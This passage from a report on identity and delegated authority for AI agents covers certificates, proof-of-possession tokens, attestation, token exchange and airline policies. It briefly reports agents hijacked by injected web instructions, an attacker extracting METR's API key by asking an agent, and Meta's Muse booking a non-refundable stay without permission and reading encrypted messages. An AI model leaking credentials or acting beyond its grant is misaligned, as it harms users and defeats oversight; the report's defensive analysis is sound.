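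*AID-1* (Watts, 2026), an independent researcher's draft with no status as a standard, sets out rules for keeping such facts separate. A valid signature doesn't prove identity, proof of identity doesn't prove delegation, and delegation doesn't prove that a particular action is allowed. The system checking an agent must test each separately. If it can't complete a required test, it must return "indeterminate", which never counts as permission. The overnight agent shows why this is sensible. After midnight, its signature and the engineer's grant are still valid, but its model is no longer the one the developer tested. A system that checked only whether this was the engineer's agent would let it in.

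## What an AI agent can use as authentication factors

The engineer's agent could still sign correctly after midnight because its private key hadn't changed, although its model had. A service that wanted stronger evidence from a person would ask for a second factor. An agent has no fingerprint, and it can't use a passkey on its own because a passkey requires a human gesture every time (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*).

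The distinction between something known and something held also mostly disappears for software. A password and a private key are both strings of bits, and a thief who can read an agent's files can copy both. An agent that presents both has therefore shown one factor twice. Behaviour can't replace a fingerprint either, because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same prompt can lead an agent to act differently each time.

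That leaves four kinds of evidence about an agent:

- a key that it holds;
- the software it is running;
- the hardware it is running on, and where;
- an operator who vouches for it.

They deserve the name "multi-factor" only if an attacker needs a different method to get each one.

### API keys in current practice

An API key is the weakest form of the first kind, since a thief who copies it can use it from any machine until someone revokes it. Someone who copies the agent's *container* (a package with a program and everything it needs to run) often gets the key too, because developers tend to store it in the agent's settings.

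Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software package, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used AI coding tools it found on those machines to search for secrets. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of these, 53% relied on long-lived API keys or similar tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another service.

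In a survey of over 900 executives and practitioners published by Gravitee, 45.6% of technical teams said they use shared API keys for authentication between agents, according to The Nexus Guard's *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*. This is the most quoted figure on practice, but it doesn't measure how often agents use shared keys to log in to other services. Gravitee (2026) sells software for managing agents, so it benefits from alarming results. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* describes a December 2025 survey of 750 people by the polling firm Opinion Matters, but the smaller number suggests that this was a different sample.

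A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly found that the most common methods of authenticating agents were static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts. Only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their systems could manage agent identities. Strata Identity, which also sells products, took part in this survey, so neither survey is free of commercial interests. The exact percentages matter less than the effect of sharing keys. If ten agents use one key, a service can't tell which of them made a request, and revoking the key stops all ten.

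### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify a running program

*SPIFFE* is an open standard that gives a running program a name and a short-lived certificate, so nobody has to store a secret in the program beforehand. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use it in production, according to *AIP* (2026). *SPIRE*, its reference implementation, has a central server and a helper program on every machine, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent", though it involves no AI.) For the overnight agent, SPIRE would work as follows:

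1. *Registration.* An administrator gives the server a name for the agent, such as "test-runner", and lists the properties a program must have to receive that name. These might be the account it runs under and the hash of its container.
2. *Checking the machine.* The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it gets an identity document for the machine from Amazon, and the server checks the document with Amazon. Elsewhere, it might use a key in a security chip.
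3. *Preparing certificates.* The server tells the helper which names belong on that machine. The helper generates a key pair for each name, and the server signs the certificates.
4. *Checking the program.* When the agent starts, it asks the helper for its identity without presenting any credential. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then compares that process's properties with the registration.
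5. *Issue.* If they match, the helper hands over the certificate and private key. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper renews it.
6. *Mutual authentication.* The agent connects to the service it wants to test. On an ordinary secure website, only the site presents a certificate. In *mutual TLS*, both sides present one, and each signs data from that connection to prove that it holds the matching private key.

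A thief who copies only the certificate gains nothing, because certificates are public. A thief who also copies the private key can pose as the agent from another machine, but only until the certificate expires. METR's stolen API key, by comparison, worked for about three weeks. A copy of the stored container doesn't contain the private key, which arrives only in step 5. If a thief starts that copy on an unregistered machine, it can't pass step 2. A copy of the running container's memory, however, does contain the key. SPIFFE's identity document can also be a signed token instead of a certificate, and anyone who copies that token can use it until it expires.

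An operator can refuse to renew an agent's certificate, but the current one remains valid until it expires unless the other party also checks a list of revoked identities (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026, *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*).

The security of this method depends largely on how carefully the administrator writes the registration rules. Encryption Consulting warns that, if the rules are loose, any program on an approved machine can claim any identity registered there. For example, if the rule for "test-runner" matches any program running under the engineer's account, the installer for a malicious browser extension could get the agent's certificate.

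*AIP*, which proposes a competing protocol, argues that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents. This seems overstated for agents registered in advance, since the helper already has their certificates when they start. The objection is stronger when an agent invents new kinds of sub-agent as it works, because someone or something has to register each kind. The paper also objects that SPIRE needs dedicated servers, which are a real cost for a small company but not for one that already runs them. Its third objection is that a SPIFFE identity doesn't carry over from one agent protocol to another. For example, the certificate an agent uses for a tool call over MCP has no link to the agent card that other agents read.

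### Tokens that require a private key

Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent's request often passes through a tool gateway, so the service that finally receives it can't identify the agent from the connection. Services therefore often rely on an *access token* that travels with the request. An ordinary OAuth access token is a bearer token, like a session cookie.

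*DPoP*, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", is an extension of OAuth that ties the token to a key pair:

1. The agent generates a key pair and proves to the server that issues tokens that it holds the private key $sk$.
2. The server issues a token $T$ that contains a hash of the public key $pk$.
3. For every request, the agent sends $T$ along with a new signature:

$$s = \text{Sign}\big(sk,\; m \,\|\, u \,\|\, t \,\|\, j \,\|\, H(T)\big)$$

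Here $m$ is the type of request (such as reading or writing), $u$ the address it goes to, $t$ the time and $j$ a number the agent hasn't used before.

4. The receiving service verifies $s$ with $pk$, checks that $T$ contains the hash of that same key, and rejects the request if the address is wrong or the time is too old. It can also keep a list of recent values of $j$ to catch repeats.

A thief who copies $T$ can't produce $s$. If the thief also captures one signature, it works only briefly and only for the same type of request to the same address. Someone who controls the agent's machine for a few minutes could sign requests dated for later, so a service can require the agent to include a random number the service has just chosen.

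A thief who copies the private key and the token can do whatever the agent can until the token expires. DPoP doesn't specify where the agent must keep its key. If the key is in an ordinary file, a copy of the running container will include both the key and the token.

A key is also easier to steal if the language model can read it. The attacker who stole METR's API key got it by asking the agent. If METR had used DPoP but left the private key in a file the model could open, the same trick might have worked. Ganesan's design therefore lets the model request actions but keeps every key where the model can't read it.

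### Proof from a trusted execution environment

None of these methods would have detected the switch to a new model at midnight. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present a valid SPIFFE certificate while it runs a compromised model on a tampered machine. Stronger evidence about software has to come from something the software can't alter.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. AMD, Intel and Amazon offer different versions. *Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere check what is running inside:

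1. The processor hashes the software as it loads. This hash is the *measurement*, $M$.
2. The agent generates a key pair inside the TEE.
3. A verifier on another machine sends a fresh random number, $N$.
4. The processor signs a report with a key $sk_c$ that never leaves the hardware:

$$r = \text{Sign}\big(sk_c,\; M \,\|\, N \,\|\, H(pk)\big)$$

5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for $M$ on a list of approved software. If both checks succeed, it issues a short-lived credential for $pk$ or releases the secrets the agent needs.

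A thief can't use the report $r$, because it contains an old $N$ and a public key whose private key is still inside the TEE. But if the agent then uses a bearer token, a thief can steal that instead. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) ties each token for an action to the measurement so that a compromised program elsewhere on the same machine can't reuse it.

A thief who copies the container doesn't get the private key, but can start the copy in their own genuine TEE, where it will have the same $M$. A verifier that checks only the software and the manufacturer's signature would approve it. The thief can't change the program without changing $M$, but can choose its inputs. The verifier therefore also has to check that the machine belongs to the right company, or that the company has vouched for this particular key.

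A measurement covers only what the processor hashed. Many agents are small programs that send text to a model on the supplier's computers. If the overnight agent works this way, the supplier can replace the model and $M$ will stay the same. Putting the model in a TEE as well would solve this if the supplier agrees to publish the model's measurements. Even then, $M$ doesn't change when the agent reads a web page containing instructions that hijack it, so a hijacked agent can still produce a valid report.

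### Signatures from the agent's provider

A public website usually can't inspect the machine an agent runs on, and it has no shared administrator to register the agent. *Web Bot Auth* identifies only the agent's provider. The provider publishes its public keys in a directory and signs each request the agent makes. The signature covers the website's address and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key, verifies the signature and decides how to treat that provider's traffic.

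An AI provider can vouch for an agent by signing its requests, which helps against impostors that falsely claim to come from a well-known AI company. But the signature identifies only the provider and doesn't show what the user authorized. Suppose a shop receives two signed orders for the same laptop, one from an agent whose user asked it to buy the laptop and the other from an agent that misunderstood a request for a price comparison. Both orders would have equally valid signatures.

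An attacker who copies a signed request can reuse it at the same site until it expires, unless the site rejects requests it has already received. Anyone who has the provider's private key can impersonate every agent that signs with it. If the provider signs requests on its own gateway, copying an agent's container doesn't expose the key, but the gateway becomes a much more valuable target than any one agent.

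### Amazon's preview and the internet drafts

In late 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview that applies the SPIFFE approach to agents in its cloud. According to Biometric Update, several agents can operate under one AWS role, so access rules cannot distinguish between them. The preview gives each workload its own identity, using attestation from the AWS service that runs it. Customers can use these identities in access policies and find them in activity logs. The workload can also present a SPIFFE certificate or signed token to services outside AWS. The preview supports two AWS services, one for running containers and one for running agents.

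At its re:Invent conference, AWS also announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026). A related tool, the IAM Credential Broker, entered public preview on 29 November. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* explains that the broker stores long-lived OAuth secrets and gives the agent only short-lived access tokens. But it can also supply API keys. When an outside service accepts nothing else, the agent still receives a credential that anyone who steals it can use.

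Common standards are less advanced than these products suggest. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has already standardized DPoP, but Web Bot Auth is still a draft. SPIFFE is well established, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the method for using it to authenticate programs to OAuth servers is also still a draft.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the main proposal for agents. Its six authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It treats agents as workloads and applies existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. The first version, from March 2026, called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity", as SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and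 replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. The early version's security considerations section contained only a note to write it later, so the group could still change a great deal.

Other drafts add missing kinds of evidence. Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, propose independent identities for agents. According to *AIP*, the draft's credential links an agent's identity to its owner's, which works between two parties but not when one agent passes work to another. Ganesan mentions a draft that ties an agent's identity to hardware-signed evidence of its model and policy, and another that makes a key usable only while a verified person is at the device. An IETF draft (2025) proposed assurance levels for machine authentication, much like those NIST has for people, but it was due to expire in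 January 2026.

### When one machine supplies all the evidence

SPIRE gives a program its key only if the machine and the software both pass a check, so it appears to combine three factors. But the server checks only the machine. Once the server has accepted it, a helper on that machine generates the private keys, queries the local operating system about the program and checks whether its properties match.

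An attacker with administrator rights on that machine can read the agent's private key and make another program look like the agent. Such a compromise is the shared event $c$ from the arithmetic of two-factor logins, so adding a third fact reported by the same operating system would hardly help. SPIRE limits the damage to identities registered for that machine, because the server sends the helper only those.

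Better hardware changes what an attacker can achieve with each compromise. Ganesan grades the protection of an agent's keys from AL0, for keys held in ordinary software, to AL3, for keys held in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that also isolates the agent's code. An identity backed only by the cloud platform's assertion gets AL1.

| What the attacker has | Key in software (AL0 or AL1) | Key in a security chip (AL2) | Key and agent in a TEE (AL3) |
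|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the stored container | Any key stored in it | No key | No key, but software with the same measurement |
| A malicious program under the agent's account | Usually the key | No key, but perhaps signatures | Neither, from outside the TEE |
| Administrator rights on the machine | The key, and control of the local software check | No key, but signatures on request | Power to stop the agent, but not to read its key |

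The middle column is easy to overestimate. A security chip prevents an attacker from stealing the key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove to the chip which program requested a signature, so an attacker who stays on the machine can keep requesting signatures. This misuse is harder to do at scale than key theft, and it ends when someone removes the attacker from the machine.

In a TEE, the key, the measurement and the signed report all depend on the same processor, so an attacker who breaks its isolation could get all three. Ganesan's threat model excludes physical attacks on secure hardware. AWS's preview also depends on a single party, because AWS runs the machine, attests to the workload and issues its identity. This is sensible for a customer who already trusts AWS with the data, but it gives the customer no independent evidence if AWS makes a mistake.

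### A design with factors that fail separately

Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* separates the evidence further by adding an engineer with another device. A program outside the agent's account controls a hardware key for each service. The software that launches the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, as a browser does for a passkey, so the model can't choose which address the signature covers. The engineer uses an ordinary passkey to sign a *mandate*, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when its permission ends. The engineer must also approve each risky action, on a phone if necessary.

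If publishing a software package in the agent's name requires both a signature from the agent's hardware and an approval from the engineer's passkey, malware on the agent's machine might obtain the signature but can't forge the approval. The passkey adds little protection unless it is on a separate device, such as the engineer's phone. The phone must also generate its own summary of the action from the request it is signing. If a compromised machine supplies the summary, it could display "run test suite" while requesting a signature for "publish package".

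The design also includes a counter to detect copied keys. Each signature carries a higher number than the last, and the service revokes the credential if a number fails to increase. Suppose a thief copies a software key after signature 40 and uses it for number 41. When the real agent next signs, it also sends 41, and the service revokes the credential for both of them. By then the thief has already carried out one action, and if the real agent never signs again, the service doesn't detect the copy.

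*aiAuthZ* (2026) checks every tool call against the person who most recently authorised the session, whereas SPIFFE and OAuth attach identity to a program or a token. The check runs outside the agent's machine, so someone who takes over that machine would still have to get each call past it.

Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the *Agent Authenticator* and reports no measurements, so the case for its security rests on an informal argument. Human approval is probably its weakest part in daily use, since people who get many requests may stop reading them, as they do with login prompts. The overnight agent also can't get approval while its engineer is asleep, so any action that requires a tap on the phone has to wait until morning. For all other actions, the agent relies on the authority the engineer gave it the evening before.

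## Agents that act for a person, by shared login or delegated authority

The engineer could have lent the overnight agent a personal login, so that everything it did appeared under the engineer's name. This is *impersonation*, even though the engineer agrees to it. The alternative is *delegation*, in which the agent logs in as itself and presents a limited grant of authority that can be traced back to the engineer. An employer can insist on delegation because it controls both the agent and the systems the agent enters, whereas an airline does not control its customers' assistants.

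*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three things that an outside service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the particular action. If the agent logs in with the person's password, the service can't verify any of these, because the login appears to come from the person.

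### How an agent turns two factors into one

Suppose a traveller protects an airline account with a password and a code sent by text message. To let an AI agent book flights, the traveller gives it access to a password manager, a mailbox and the phone's messages. The airline still requires two factors, but anyone who takes control of the agent gets both.

In the earlier formula $P = c + (1-c)\,pq$, a hijacked agent adds to $c$, the probability of an event that exposes both factors at once. If an attacker would otherwise steal both with probability 0.001, and hijacks the agent with an invented probability of 0.03, then

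$$P = 0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.001 \approx 0.031$$

which is 31 times higher than before. The damage can also spread beyond the airline. Any service that emails password-reset links to that mailbox is now open to the agent, including services the traveller never meant to share.

Agents with this much access are already on sale. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026 that can open other apps, send emails and make payments, according to The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks*. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes internal chats, obtained by Reuters, in which employees testing Muse complained that it booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission and read encrypted Signal messages. Meta called these "isolated incidents".

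A shared login also makes it hard to work out afterwards who did what. At an industry event, Michael Zureik, an adviser to the identity company Indicio, described a hypothetical household assistant that has a woman's frequent flyer login and redeems 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account, but the airline can confirm only that the miles are gone. A colleague of Zureik's at the same event cited a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of IT and security professionals couldn't tell an AI's actions from a person's.

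### NIST's post on credential sharing and the NCCoE project

In August 2026, NIST's post *Back to the Future* warned that giving agents one's own credentials had quickly become common, though it doesn't estimate how common. Its main objection is that sharing credentials undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to show later that a particular party approved a transaction, which matters especially for payments and health records. The same problem arises when an employee runs an agent on a laptop under their own account. The agent can then do anything the employee can, and its actions appear in the logs as the employee's.

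NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking these to the person or system operating the agent. It thinks existing standards can already do much of this inside a company. Consumer services are harder because a bank can't control its customers' agents and may not be able to distinguish them from the customers. NIST concludes that the secure method must also be the easy one. This seems right, since pasting in a password takes ten seconds and works on nearly every website.

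The post is part of a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The public could comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The centre received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to break with them more radically. The project now also covers consumer agents, which the concept paper had left for later.

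The centre has since published a summary of the comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) In October, NIST followed with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity separate from the people it works for, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten principles. The centre plans to build demonstrations and publish a practice guide, but nobody has yet shown that the principles work together.

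### Buying a flight for up to $500

Suppose the traveller delegates instead. The agent may buy one ticket for up to $500 before midnight, and it wants to use a second agent to compare fares. OAuth has an extension for this called *token exchange*, in which a server accepts one token and issues another with a different holder or narrower permissions. If the airline supports it, the booking could work like this:

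1. The traveller logs in on the airline's own page with a passkey. The page lists what the booking agent wants to do, and the traveller agrees.
2. The airline's *authorization server*, which issues its tokens, gives the booking agent a token tied to the agent's own private key.
3. The booking agent sends the server this token and another that identifies the search agent. It requests permission for the search agent to look up fares and nothing else.
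4. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one for the search agent.
5. The search agent looks up fares and reports a flight for $460.
6. The booking agent buys the ticket with its own token.

The two tokens would have these fields:

| Field | Booking agent's token | Search agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| `sub`, the person | The traveller | The traveller |
| `act`, the party acting | The booking agent | The search agent, with the booking agent nested inside |
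| `aud`, where the token works | The airline's search and sales services | The airline's search service |
| `authorization_details`, the permissions | Search, and buy one ticket for up to $500 | Search |
| `exp`, when it expires | Midnight | In ten minutes |
| `cnf`, the key it is tied to | The booking agent's | The search agent's |

If an agent impersonated the traveller by logging in with their password, the resulting token would name the traveller and have no `act` field, so nobody could later tell the agent's actions from the traveller's. When the token also identifies the agent in `act`, the airline can charge the traveller's card and still block the agent.

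A World Bank report, also described by Biometric Update, recommends recording additional facts with every grant, including who made it, its current status and whether the agent may delegate further. The limit on delegation matters because a traveller may trust a booking agent but not want it to pass a travel plan to a search agent from an unknown company.

### How authority narrows, and how a limit can leak

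At each step, the new token should allow no more than the old one. If $R$ is the set of permitted actions, $L$ the spending limit and $e$ the expiry time, then

$$R_2 \subseteq R_1, \qquad L_2 \le L_1, \qquad e_2 \le e_1$$

where 1 is the booking agent's token and 2 the search agent's. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this. The standard leaves the server to decide what to issue, and a badly configured one could give the search agent permission to buy.

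Narrowing each token is also not enough for money. Suppose the booking agent hires two buying agents and gets each of them a token for up to $500. Neither token exceeds the original, but together the two agents can spend $1,000. The server also has to ensure that

$$L_a + L_b \le L_1$$

or keep a running total that every purchase reduces. The same mistake can happen with a single agent, if a payment page freezes and the agent tries again.

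A payment service can also enforce the limit. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare, the web security company, offers wallets for agents with optional spending limits and lists of approved merchants. Such a wallet would block a second $460 purchase even if the airline's server failed to record the first, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from buying a $460 ticket to the wrong city.

### Approval on a separate device

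Now suppose the cheapest flight costs $540. The agent needs new permission, but the traveller is at dinner and not looking at the computer the agent runs on. *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets a program ask an authorization server to contact the user on another device:

1. The booking agent sends the server a request that identifies the traveller and the purchase.
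2. The server gives the agent a reference number and sends a prompt to the traveller's phone.
3. The traveller reads the flight and the price, then approves with a fingerprint or refuses.
4. If the traveller approves, the server issues a token for that purchase, which the agent collects with the reference number.

The agent never handles the fingerprint or any code, so it can't approve its own request. But CIBA lets the requesting program supply a short message for the phone to display, and a hijacked agent could write a misleading one, so the server should add the price and destination itself.

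The agent also must not be able to operate the phone. If the traveller has installed an assistant that can operate other apps on that phone, the same agent may both make the request and approve it.

### Revoking a grant

If the traveller changes plans at six o'clock, the server can cancel the grant and refuse to issue more tokens. As with a certificate, the existing token may still work until it expires at midnight. A service that checks each token with the server can stop the agent at once, but it then depends on the server being available. Five-minute tokens are a compromise, since the agent loses access within five minutes after the server stops renewing them.

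Cancelling the booking agent's token doesn't automatically cancel the search agent's separate token. The token exchange standard creates no lasting link between the two, so the server has to track which tokens were issued from which. In this example, leaving the search agent's token active would do little harm, since the agent can only read fares, and only for ten minutes.

Revocation is much cruder with a shared password. The traveller has to change it and end all open sessions, which also logs out every other device and program that used the account. Companies also have trouble stopping their own agents. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a Kiteworks survey in which 60% of organisations said they couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, but advises readers to take into account that Kiteworks is a software vendor.

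### Why longer chains are hard to verify

The flight example is easy because one airline issues both tokens and runs both services. If the search agent belonged to another company and hired a third company's agent to check hotel prices, the hotel would need a reason to trust a token from a server it had never dealt with. Each company in the chain can also make mistakes. If five issuers each do their checks properly 99% of the time, and their lapses are independent, all five do so in only

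$$0.99^5 \approx 0.95$$

of cases.

The nested `act` field records earlier agents in the chain for logging, but under the token exchange standard, services are supposed to base access decisions only on the current agent. A hotel that refuses to deal with a certain booking agent therefore can't rely on standard software to detect that agent two steps back in the chain. The `sub` field can name only one person, but Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals within a single task. An assistant booking a trip for four friends would need four tokens or a group account, and a group account hides which friend agreed to what.

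NHI Management Group, an industry body, argues that existing methods rely on a stable delegation chain, while agents can start new agents mid-session and pass information between them. The service could check the whole chain before every action, but that takes time and adds points of failure. Checking only at the start is worse. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a vendor's blog post, describes scenarios from a US National Security Agency advisory in which attackers exploit permissions that a system checked once at startup and never again.

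Even a perfect chain of tokens shows only that each agent was allowed to act. Suppose the search agent reports only one fare, from an airline that pays it a commission, and the booking agent buys that ticket for under $500. Both agents have done what their tokens allow and every signature is valid, but the traveller has paid too much. In the *confused deputy* problem, a party that lacks some authority tricks one that has it into using it, and checking either party's identity won't reveal the trick. Six national cybersecurity agencies warned in May 2026 guidance, quoted by Zuplo, that the resulting audit logs can "appear legitimate and delay detection".

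Several draft standards would carry more context along the delegation chain. NIST mentions one called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to narrow authority as agents pass it on. In its comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between the detailed answers agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have deployed. For now, the best way for a service to be sure of a purchase is probably to accept only short chains and ask the person directly about anything expensive.

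### Credential brokers, x401 and Trusted Agent Delegation

Few websites can accept a delegated token from a personal agent today, so companies have started to sell workarounds that solve different parts of the problem.

A *credential broker* enters login credentials for an agent without revealing them to the model. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes one that the password manager company 1Password makes for Anthropic's Claude. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which credential Claude needs and why. The user approves with a fingerprint or face, and 1Password inserts the password and any one-time code into the page. It then checks that the page hasn't exposed them. According to the company, the credentials never enter the model or its memory, and access ends when the task does.

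If that works as described, a malicious web page can't get Claude to reveal the password, because Claude doesn't have it. This is an improvement on pasting passwords into a chat, and it needs no change by the airline. But the airline still receives an ordinary login in the traveller's name, with no information about the traveller's $500 limit. The agent can use the open session for anything the account allows, including spending miles, unless the broker or the agent's own software prevents it.

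*x401* is a protocol for checking who an AI agent acts for. A website states what it requires, such as a verified identity, a minimum age or authority to sign for a company. The agent presents a credential and an authorization, and the website checks the issuer, the claim, and whether the authorization covers this action. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that Proof, the identity company that launched x401, will submit the protocol to a FIDO Alliance working group. Proof says any conforming issuer can provide the credentials, but it also advertises its own digital identity as the only legal credential able to secure everything a person signs or delegates, which is in tension with the protocol's openness.

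x401 would help the traveller most at an airline where they have no account, because the agent could present evidence of the traveller's identity. It wouldn't help at an airline that hasn't adopted the protocol. Proof has an interest in wide adoption because it sells credentials that x401 can use. Neither its claims nor 1Password's come with independent test results.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company that first developed Worldcoin, consider the problem from the website's side. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that agents hide the many people they act for. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* repeats Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant with four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.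 If a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which client authorised it.

Their proposal, Trusted Agent Delegation, combines several levels of user identification with ways to track reputation and hold users accountable. One element is a hashed user ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. The bank could then ban the password guesser without banning Ezra's other clients. But the ID is only as reliable as whoever assigns it, since a banned user who can open a new account with the agent's provider gets a new ID. As with personhood credentials, sites must also trade off privacy against bans that carry over across sites.

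A hashed ID also doesn't settle the disputed purchase, since it shows whose account the order came from but not what that person approved. Rijo reports that Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity plan to take their work to the IETF with a coalition whose members they haven't named. Both companies have commercial reasons to promote the work. Cloudflare sells bot controls to websites. Tools for Humanity is linked to AgentKit, which lets people enrolled with World (formerly Worldcoin) attach their proof of personhood to an agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

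Governments may offer another route. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* reports that Estonia has moved to issue agents state-backed ID codes with separate permissions to view, edit or pay up to a limit. This is the closest match to the traveller's $500 grant, except that the state replaces the airline's server.

### Approval fatigue

Every design so far relies at some point on a person to read a request and decide whether to approve it. NIST warns that people who get too many requests will approve them without thinking, and compares this to attacks that flood someone's phone with login prompts until the person gives in. Careless approval is arguably worse for accountability than no approval, because the log then shows that the person agreed.

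There is little measured evidence, and NIST's post contains no figures. The closest results come from user studies in which people overlooked signs of attacks on their passkeys, but these studies tested whether people notice warnings, not whether their attention declines after many requests.

The number of approval requests could grow. A survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found about 71 agents working for each employee, according to the Indicio presentation. If each agent asked for one approval a day and the employee spent 20 seconds on each, that would take 24 minutes. Ten approvals per agent would take almost four hours, and employees would soon start spending less time on each one.

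Asking less often can therefore catch more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of an agent's harmful actions involve a payment and that the traveller spots 90% of those when payments are the only thing the agent asks about. The prompts then stop

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$$

of harmful actions. Asking about every click would cover all harmful actions, but would be an improvement only if the traveller still spotted more than 81% of them among hundreds of harmless ones. An organisation could measure this by inserting fake bad requests, much as companies test staff with fake phishing emails.

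NIST points to "flight plans" as one way to reduce prompts. The person approves a planned set of actions once, and the agent asks again only before departing from the plan. The $500 grant works the same way. NIST also warns about requests in which an agent asks its user for information it needs to continue. These are useful for choosing between a window and an aisle seat, but an agent could also ask for a password. If the user supplied it, the agent would be impersonating the user instead of acting under delegated authority.

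Some companies want stronger proof that a person gave the approval. iProov, which sells face verification, has released open-source software called HAPS that checks for a live face. Its technology chief, Dominic Forrest, argues that a passkey or password can't show whether the human or the agent authorised an action. That is true of a password and of a session that a passkey has already opened, but it is much less convincing for a fresh passkey approval on a separate phone, which needs a human gesture. A face check also doesn't address approval fatigue, because a person can look into the camera without reading the price.

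### Services that ban agents and services that admit them

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned outside AI agents from booking flights for travellers. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline said that sharing logins with AI assistants can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases or lost miles. It also argued that an agent can't declare at check-in that a bag contains no explosives, because federal rules require the passenger to do so.

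Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that the ban covers assistants working under the traveller's supervision and bookings through travel agencies, and that United says it will cancel prohibited bookings without notice. Travellers may still use AI to research flights as long as it doesn't enter United's website or app without permission.

United's security argument is strong against shared logins but weaker against delegation. A token limited to buying one $500 ticket couldn't spend miles, and the airline could send the explosives question to the passenger's phone. Regulators might not accept an answer given that way, but it would at least come from the passenger. United also has a commercial motive. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want "to create another middleman", and JetBlue's president said airlines worry that AI intermediaries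 could eventually demand payment for bookings, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*.

Other companies disagree about where to draw the line:

| Company | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| United | No bookings without written permission |
| Delta | Bookings through the customer's authenticated account, with the customer responsible |
| Southwest | Fare searches in ChatGPT, purchases on Southwest's own site |
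| Amazon | Blocks Muse |
| Walmart | Works with Meta on Muse |

Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that JPMorgan Chase also blocks agents, and suggests that little business is at stake yet. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and AI agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides, or fewer than two per million. That count can include only the agents Uber recognised. An agent using a customer's login would probably be counted as the customer, so the true number may be higher.

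The same gap makes a ban hard to enforce. Most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested got past Cloudflare's free bot controls. A ban works best against agents that identify themselves, which gives their makers a reason to stop identifying them. The traveller can then book by hand or share a password with the agent, and United will struggle to tell which happened.

Delta's policy avoids that incentive but leaves the customer to pay for an agent's mistakes. Customers may not accept this. In a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud prevention company, 65% said they would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud. Suppose the traveller's agent buys a ticket for the wrong day, and the traveller insists they asked for Friday. The airline has a log of the purchase and the agent's provider has a log of the conversation, but each company could edit its own log.

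## What a ledger adds to identity verification

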